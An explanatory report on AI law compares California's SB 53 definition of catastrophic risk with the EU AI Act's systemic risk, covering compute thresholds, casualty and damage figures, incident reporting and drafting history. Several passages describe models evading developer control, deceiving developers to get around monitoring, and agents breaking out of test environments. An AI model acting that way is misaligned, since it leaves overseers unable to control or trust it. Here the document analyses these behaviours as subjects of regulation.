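# Casualty and property-damage thresholds in AI law: California's catastrophic risk and the EU's systemic risk

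## What are the two definitions, and what does each number in them do?

California and the European Union each have a law for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots like ChatGPT. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The EU's is the AI Act, a much broader regulation with one chapter on general-purpose models. Each law defines large-scale danger, and the two definitions have little in common.

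California's statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with one of its models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The full text of the statute is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

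*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses and products that build on a model. The definition contains no casualty figure or sum of money.

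Article 3 also defines plain "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. California's legislators set a numerical minimum for severity but described probability only as "foreseeable and material". The EU's legislators set no number for either.

### Models, developers and training compute

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU defines a "general-purpose AI model" in nearly the same way, as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products.

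Both laws then sort these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26, ten times as much.

These figures are total numbers of operations. A slow cluster of chips that runs for a year can reach the same total as a fast one that runs for a month. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, an opinion piece by the privacy lawyer Haley Fine, are otherwise useful comparisons of the laws, but both wrongly give the unit as operations "per second", which measures how fast a chip runs.

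The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate the total. One works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the developer achieves. In its examples, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and 50 percent utilisation. On those assumptions, a cluster of 10,000 H100s passes 10^25 operations after about 23 days and 10^26 after about 234 days.

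The other method works from the model, and suits large language models of the standard dense design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The two thresholds count slightly different operations, so the factor of ten between them is approximate. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The Commission also wants developers to count the computation used to generate privately held synthetic training data, including discarded samples. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns.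 SB 53 has no comparable list. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin of error.

Under SB 53, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained one or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The EU's counterpart to the developer is the "provider", the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is headquartered.

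### Three jobs for a number

A number in this kind of law can determine which models or companies the law covers (a scope threshold), which dangers those companies have to look for (a harm threshold), or which events they have to report. The five main figures divide up as follows.

| Figure | Who is covered? | Which dangers must a developer assess? | Which events must it report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
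| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Yes: creates a presumption that a model belongs in the top tier | No | No |
| 10^26 operations (California) | Yes: makes a model a frontier model | No | No |
| $500 million in annual revenue (California) | Yes: adds the heavier duties | No | No |
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured (California) | No | Yes | For some incidents |
| More than $1 billion in property damage (California) | No | Yes | For some incidents |

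The two compute thresholds have different legal force. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above 10^25 is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same class. California's 10^26 threshold is part of the definition itself, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by showing that a model is weak or harmless, and no state agency can extend coverage to a model below the threshold.

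CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher. None of the three is from Anthropic or Google, which suggests that the count misses models whose compute outsiders cannot estimate well.

Some of California's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering such things as its intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic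 risk. CSIS misreads the statute as covering only developers above the revenue threshold. In practice the difference may be small, because the civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. Fine points out that the law does not address enforcement against the rest.

The harm figures apply once a developer is already covered. A large frontier developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and its transparency reports must summarise the assessments and their results. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion set the size of disaster that these assessments address. A model that might plausibly contribute to ten deaths and little property damage in one incident poses no catastrophic risk under the statute.

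The harm figures apply to only some of the incidents that must be reported. SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident, and two of them depend on catastrophic risk: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The other two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), including theft or tampering, and loss of control of a model. For those, death or bodily injury is enough, with no minimum number of victims, so a developer may have to report an incident that injures one person. The EU's list of "serious incidents" also includes the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. It covers serious harm to property or the environment too, without setting a minimum amount.

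### The harm figures do not select the models

Many people take SB 53 to be a law about models that could kill more than 50 people. The Argentine newspaper behind La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, for example, described its duties as falling on companies whose models are capable of generating catastrophic risks, although the same article goes on to give the compute threshold correctly. (It also put the casualty figure at "50 or more". The statute requires more than 50, so the count starts at 51, and a committee analysis by the California State Assembly has the same wording.)

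Whether SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model depends on the computing power used to train it, however dangerous the model is. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and every test suggests that the model could not hurt anyone. The company still has to apply its framework to the model, assess it for catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the result, even if it finds no such risk. If another company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations that is very good at helping people make a biological weapon, that model is not a frontier model, and the company owes no transparency report or catastrophic risk assessment for it in California. In the EU, the same model would be above the 10^25 threshold, and the presumption of systemic risk would apply.

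The EU's vocabulary may be one source of the confusion. The Act calls its top tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so the name of the class includes the danger that providers must assess. California uses separate terms, "frontier models" for the class and "catastrophic risk" for the danger, and a model can belong to the class without posing the danger.

California's legislators knew that a model's training compute does not always match the danger it poses. They wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require further legislation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models it targeted, as quoted by CSIS. The Commission also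 calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

The case for using a compute threshold anyway is mostly practical. A developer has to book its chips before training starts, so it can work out early whether it will cross the threshold. The EU relies on this when it requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, even if training is still under way. Nobody can count a model's casualties in advance, so a law that covered only models able to cause 51 casualties would leave each developer to settle a hard scientific question before it knew whether the law applied. A developer that had not looked for the danger could also claim to be exempt.

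Both laws also include ways to revisit their compute figures. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which set the law's scope. The definition of catastrophic risk is not included, so its figures of 50 people and $1 billion have no scheduled review. In the EU, the Commission can itself amend the 10^25 figure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to amend it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

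### When the laws took effect

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). CSIS gives the effective date as January 2027, but that is when the first annual reports by state agencies are due.

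The Commission could not enforce the EU duties during their first year. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply.

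## What does California's definition of catastrophic risk cover?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a risk qualifies only if it meets conditions on the likelihood of the harm, its size and the model's conduct, and comes from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Three exclusions follow the definition.

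Under the statute, a weapon is not enough by itself to make a risk catastrophic. If a model gave expert help with a nerve agent that could foreseeably injure ten people and no more, the risk would not qualify. Press summaries sometimes treat the statute's conditions as alternatives. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) listed 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, and more than $1 billion of theft or damage as if any one were enough.

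The four activities cover a model's whole life. "Storage" covers the risk that someone steals the model from the developer's servers, and "use" covers a model that only the company's own staff have run. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore send a model to outside testers without first publishing a transparency report, although any catastrophic risk that arises during testing still fits the definition.

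### How likely must the harm be?

The statute's only words on probability are "foreseeable" and "material", and legislators defined neither. One model might have a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people, while another is almost certain to contribute to 40 deaths. The second model's expected death toll is about 40, compared with 10 for the first, but only the first can pose a catastrophic risk because 40 deaths fall below the casualty threshold. It is unclear whether a 1 percent chance is "material".

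In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, using thresholds set in its own framework. A developer that wrongly tells the public that a risk is negligible does not violate the ban on false statements if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it does not have to be the main cause. If a terrorist releases a pathogen that a model helped him grow, the model's help can count even though the terrorist is the main cause. How much help is material is also an open question. A model that saves a team of trained virologists a week of reading presumably contributes less than one that helps an amateur complete a step he could not have managed alone.

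### More than 50 people

Deaths and serious injuries count together towards the casualty figure, so one death and 50 serious injuries would be enough, as would 51 serious injuries and no deaths. Summaries often leave out the injuries. For example, Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) described the threshold as an event capable of killing more than 50 people. The victims can be anywhere in the world because the definition doesn't limit them to Californians.

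The act doesn't define "serious injury" either. Elsewhere it uses "bodily injury" (for some reportable incidents) and "serious physical injury" (for the 24-hour reporting deadline), so a lawyer could argue that plain "serious injury" is wider and includes severe psychological harm. Courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. But the drafters may have been inconsistent, and nothing else in the definition suggests that they had psychological harm in mind.

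The definition of serious injury could determine whether a chemical attack exceeds the casualty threshold. If 20 people die and 200 are kept in hospital overnight for observation, the attack exceeds the threshold only if at least 31 of the 200 count as seriously injured.

### More than $1 billion in property

The $1 billion property threshold covers "damage to, or loss of, property", and the act defines property as "tangible or intangible", so it includes software, data and trade secrets as well as buildings and machines. "Loss of" also covers theft, where the owner no longer has the property even though it may be undamaged. The statute provides no method for valuing a wiped database or a stolen chip design, and it does not adjust the threshold for inflation.

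The act does not count "loss of value of equity" as damage to or loss of property. This exclusion is easy to miss because it is outside the definition of catastrophic risk, in section 22757.16, after the penalties. Section 1107.2 of the Labor Code repeats it for the whistleblower part of the act. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists it with the exclusions from catastrophic risk.

If a cyberattack cuts a company's market value by $5 billion, none of that drop counts toward the property-damage threshold. But if a model stole $2 billion worth of shares from people's brokerage accounts, that loss would presumably count, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves and not just some of their value.

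It is less clear whether lost income counts as property damage, because the statute does not mention it. If a cyberattack closed a large port for two weeks, the wrecked control systems would be damaged property, but the shipping companies' lost revenue might be a much larger sum.

On the wording alone, the case against counting lost income toward the $1 billion threshold looks stronger than the case for it. Money that a business hoped to earn is not something it owned and then lost. A share is property, so legislators needed a special rule to exclude falls in share prices, but they needed no such rule for future income. There is still a fair argument for counting lost income, because property includes intangible property, falls in share prices are the only financial loss the act excludes by name, and courts must read the act liberally. Contracts already signed are a middle case, because lawyers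 commonly treat contractual rights as intangible property. The answer could decide whether the harm from a cyberattack that destroys little but stops a lot of business passes $1 billion.

### What is a single incident?

The act does not define "single incident", and some AI-related harms have no obvious boundaries. Suppose a model acting alone releases a computer worm that does $600,000 of damage at each of 2,000 companies, or $1.2 billion in total. The harm exceeds the property-damage threshold if the release of the worm is the incident, but each break-in falls far below it if counted separately. Treating the release as the incident seems more natural, because all the damage follows from one act. It is less natural to count 60 murders as a single incident when 60 people committed them after each getting advice from the same model on different days.

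The phrase "arising from a single incident" may also not apply to casualties at all. It comes after the casualty figure, in the words "damage to, or loss of, property arising from a single incident", and read strictly, it could describe only the property damage. Courts often attach a phrase like this to the nearest thing it could describe, particularly when, as here, no comma separates the two. The layout of the codified section, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, does not settle the question, since both figures and the incident are in the same unbroken paragraph.

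However, applying "single incident" only to the property figure would have odd results. The list of model conduct is part of the same phrase, which describes an incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following". If neither the phrase nor the list applied to casualties, any foreseeable risk of 51 deaths would be catastrophic, over any number of years and from any cause, including bad medical advice given to one patient at a time. The list also includes murder and assault, which would have little purpose there if it applied only to the property figure, because they injure people and do not usually damage property. A court would probably apply "single incident" to both figures, as Jefferson Public Radio did in its summary.

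### What does the model have to do?

The incident must involve the model doing one of three things. One is giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This category does not include conventional explosives, guns or drones.

The definition also covers a model that carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, but only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This condition makes the definition narrower for hacking than for weapons, since a model that helps a person make a biological weapon is covered even if the person directs it at every step. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the case seems to fall outside this part of the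 definition because humans supervised the model throughout.

Legislators may not have intended that. In the act's findings, they gave "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example of catastrophic risk and said such risks come from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". A court could use the findings to decide that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful human oversight", although that stretches the words. A more common case may be a person who gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work. The act does not specify how closely someone must watch for the oversight to be meaningful.

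The comparison with human crimes is hard to apply because murder and theft depend partly on what the person intended. The test is whether the model's conduct would be a crime if a human had done it, but the statute doesn't specify what state of mind to assume for that human. This part of the definition probably doesn't cover ordinary accidents. For example, a model running a railway's signals might make a mistake that kills 60 passengers, but a human signaller who made the same mistake would not normally be guilty of murder.

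The last kind of conduct is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This requires no crime, so a model that escapes its operators' control and then accidentally causes a disaster would qualify. The railway model would not qualify if it stayed under its operators' control. The definition therefore excludes some very large accidents caused by models operating as instructed.

The definition also leaves out harms that build up gradually or aren't measured in casualties or property damage, such as discrimination, job losses and damage to children's mental health.

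### The exclusions

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The most important covers information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion applies to a model's output if the information is in a chemistry textbook, for example, but not if it is available elsewhere only from a rival's chatbot.

The exclusion is difficult to apply when each fact is public but the combination is not. A model might collect 40 details from 40 papers and put them in the right order, or look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain what went wrong. Neither output seems to be available elsewhere in "substantially similar form", so the exclusion probably does not cover them. Much of the practical help a model could give a weapon-maker may be of this kind.

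The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", but has no equivalent exclusion for state or foreign governments. Under a separate clause at the end of the act, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products, where the surrounding software could be at fault.

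### Which duties depend on the definition?

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers have to examine and disclose. The law does not forbid anyone to build or release a model that poses such a risk.

A large frontier developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the company applies when a model reaches one, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. The company chooses its own thresholds but must comply with the framework it publishes. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

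Large developers must also state, in the transparency report due with every new or substantially modified frontier model, how far third-party evaluators took part in the risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

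Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it has set out in writing, a large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Developers submit the summaries through an online portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The portal also accepts incident reports from developers and members of the public.

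California bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their frameworks.

The act's whistleblower protections apply the term "catastrophic risk" to any foundation model, not only frontier models, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a risk from one of its smaller models. The protections cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not protect an employee who foresees a $2 billion theft that would hurt nobody, although the risk of such a theft could count as catastrophic.

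An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The legislature removed contractors from the protection before it passed the bill. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended protecting contractors and former employees, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

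The penalties are small compared with the harm that the definition describes. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach of the act's reporting rules, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

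Causing a catastrophe is not one of the four violations. For that, the state has to rely on other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place. When California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a hacking incident, he alleged a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### Which incidents must developers report?

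The amount of harm that makes a critical safety incident reportable varies from one kind of incident to another.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Do the figures of 50 people and $1 billion matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from the catastrophe | Yes |
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorisation | Any death or bodily injury | No |
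| The developer loses control of a model | Any death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None | Yes: the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, though one minor injury is enough. If thieves copy the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The developer also does not have to report a model that escapes its control and does $900 million of damage to computer systems without injuring anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes.

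Property damage alone is reportable only when a catastrophic risk has materialised. The natural reading is that the actual damage must exceed $1 billion. The wording also allows a reading in which a foreseeable risk of a huge loss has "materialised" even though the actual loss was smaller. That reading would let the state learn of incidents that could have been much worse, but it would be odd to say that a risk of more than 50 casualties had materialised when 12 people were hurt.

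The rule on deception is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. It applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer itself, so lying to a customer is not enough, and only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If researchers test whether a model will disable its monitoring and lie about it, they do not have to report that it did. If a model does the same during a test of its programming skills, they may have to report it if the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

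A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline does not apply to a death that has already happened if no one else is in danger, so the developer has 15 days to report it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the act does not define "discover". A company therefore has to decide whether the deadline runs from when an engineer sees something strange in a log or from when managers conclude that it meets the definition of an incident.

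The report must give the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year. It may also let developers comply through any federal reporting scheme that is at least roughly as strict.

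CalMatters described the bar for reportable incidents as high, and Newsom apparently came to agree. In September 2026, after several AI agents had broken out of test environments, he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November, recommends measures including wider incident reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations are not binding and need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

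### The yearly review

The California Department of Technology's first yearly review is due by 1 January 2027 and covers the scope definitions but not the harm figures. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited public comments on the scope definitions until 1 June 2026. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before it starts training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check this. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the act's purposes.

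The department does not appear to have published the review by mid-November 2026. The review's entry in California's list of mandated reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the due date but no filing.

Only the legislature can change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, whatever the department recommends about computing power or revenue. None of the November recommendations that Jefferson Public Radio listed would change either figure. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.

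## Where did the figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from?

California legislators tried several harm thresholds before they settled on 50 people and $1 billion. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, had a damage threshold of $500 million and no casualty number. By March 2025, SB 53 had thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, and legislators lowered the casualty figure to 50 that summer. In their analyses of the bill, legislative staff gave no reason for the change.

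### SB 1047 and "critical harm"

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and it required their developers to guard against "critical harm". Harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted if it caused "mass casualties". Harm from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, counted if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted.

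SB 1047 did not say how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", so a developer whose model might help someone kill 20 people could not have told from the text whether that qualified. SB 53 at least settles that question by giving a number.

Much more depended on the definition in SB 1047 than in SB 53. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures against critical harm before they began training. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, a ban that SB 53 does not include. An outside auditor would have checked developers'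 compliance.

The penalties in SB 1047 were also larger, at up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for repeat offences. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied when a violation led to death, bodily harm, theft, property damage or an imminent risk to public safety, even if the harm was below $500 million.

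Legislators had no past AI disasters on which to base a figure. In a 2024 analysis, California State Assembly staff described the models the bill targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

### What did Newsom object to?

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how SB 1047 selected models. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

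Newsom did not object to the $500 million figure or to the undefined "mass casualties", so his veto does not explain why Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had different harm figures. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules that drew on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Although he had criticized selecting models by size, SB 53 kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, with much lighter duties attached to it.

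### The working group report

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on regulation. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. The group published its final report in June 2025.

The group recommended more transparency from developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment. It also found that, since the March 2025 draft of its report, evidence had grown that models add to the risk of novices making weapons and to concerns about loss of control. Wiener's office quoted this finding in a California State Senate press release.

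Its advice on thresholds was about which models and companies a law should cover. The group thought training compute might work best as an easy-to-apply first filter to find developers that deserve closer attention. It warned against using company size, since a small company can build an influential and risky model and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. It also wanted policymakers to be able to change both the threshold values and what they measure.

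Legislators followed some of this advice by having the California Department of Technology review the scope definitions every year. But they also added a revenue threshold, the kind of company-level test the group had warned against. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning when they asked legislators to change the bill.

Committee staff relied on the group's idea of "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines, for the definition of catastrophic risk. They argued that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could combine that information and guide them through making one. They made a similar argument about cyberattacks, which once required a skilled computer scientist.

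This is a reason to include weapons and autonomous cyberattacks in the definition and to exclude information that is already public, but not to choose 100 people, 50 people or $1 billion as the threshold. A model could greatly increase the risk of an attack that kills 20 people, or barely increase the risk of one that kills 20,000.

The figures also can't have come from the final report, because SB 53 already contained thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion in March 2025, about three months before the group published the report.

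### SB 53 from March to September 2025

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that legislators amended it seven times between February and September 2025. The 27 March version dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that version defined "critical risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property".

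At that stage, the definition determined only which employee warnings the law would protect. The harm could come from a weapon, a cyberattack, a model evading control, or a model committing a crime with limited human intervention. It did not have to come from a single incident.

The March version included crimes that require only recklessness or gross negligence, so it could have covered some accidents that the enacted definition leaves out. For example, it could have applied if a model running a railway's signals made an error that killed 120 passengers, and a human signaller who made the same error would have been guilty of a crime of gross negligence.

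In July, Wiener turned SB 53 into a broader transparency bill that required published safety protocols and incident reports. The term "critical risk" became "catastrophic risk", and the two figures stayed the same, though many more duties now depended on them. The new version required the harm to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability.

The closest thing to an explanation of the figures comes from this stage. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 16 July, an earlier analysis with the same title as the September one, that the "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". That explains why legislators wanted large numbers, but not why they chose these over other large numbers, such as 200 people or $2 billion.

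By 2 September, the casualty figure was more than 50. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of that day's text for the full Assembly, repeats a paragraph from the July analysis almost word for word but replaces 100 with 50. Legislators had amended the bill twice since the July version, on 17 July and 2 September. The committee staff's summary of the changes agreed at the July hearing does not include the casualty figure, so the reduction probably came on 2 September, after the bill had passed through the Appropriations Committee.

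Staff did not explain the reduction. For the next version, dated 5 September, California Legislature analysts listed 13 amendments made since the July hearing, but did not mention the new casualty figure. One item is "narrowing and refining various definitions", but halving the figure widens the definition of catastrophic risk, since a disaster with 80 casualties now exceeds the threshold.

Most of the other amendments also narrowed the bill or eased its requirements, and committee staff said they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The lower casualty figure may have been a concession to the bill's supporters in return for these changes. The timing fits this explanation, but the staff analyses contain no direct evidence for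 it.

Legislators had little time to discuss the final text. When the privacy committee reheard the bill on 11 September, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limited testimony to two witnesses per side, with two minutes each, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Her staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 on 13 September.

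### What else changed in the definition?

Legislators lowered the casualty figure but narrowed the conduct that could count. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted version covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model through an attack on a hospital network and 150 patients died, the July version would have covered the attack, but the enacted version probably would not.

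The deleted words may matter in court. Without "assist in", it is harder to argue that the enacted definition covers criminals who use a model as a tool. Deleting "scheme, or course of conduct" could also help a developer argue that many separate break-ins by one computer worm are not a single incident. A court might instead decide that legislators were only simplifying the text.

Legislators also replaced "damage to rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property". A business that loses payments due under a signed contract could have argued that it had lost a right in money. That argument is weaker under the enacted wording, although property still includes intangible property. The exclusion for falls in the value of equity was another late addition.

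The statute's grammar leaves room for dispute about whether the phrase "single incident" applies to casualties as well as property damage. The drafting history favours applying it to casualties too. In both committee analyses, staff listed the two figures side by side and then wrote that "such harm must arise from a single incident". California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute's wording is ambiguous.

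The September amendments also narrowed the duty to report incidents. Under the July version, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, and a loss of control that damaged only property. The amendments required death or bodily injury in both cases. They also limited the reporting of a model that deceives its developer to cases where the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the casualty and damage figures now affect whether a developer must report deception.

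### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, while California's was still considering SB 53. The RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as involving 100 or more casualties, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". SB 53 used the same figures at the time but required more than 100 casualties.

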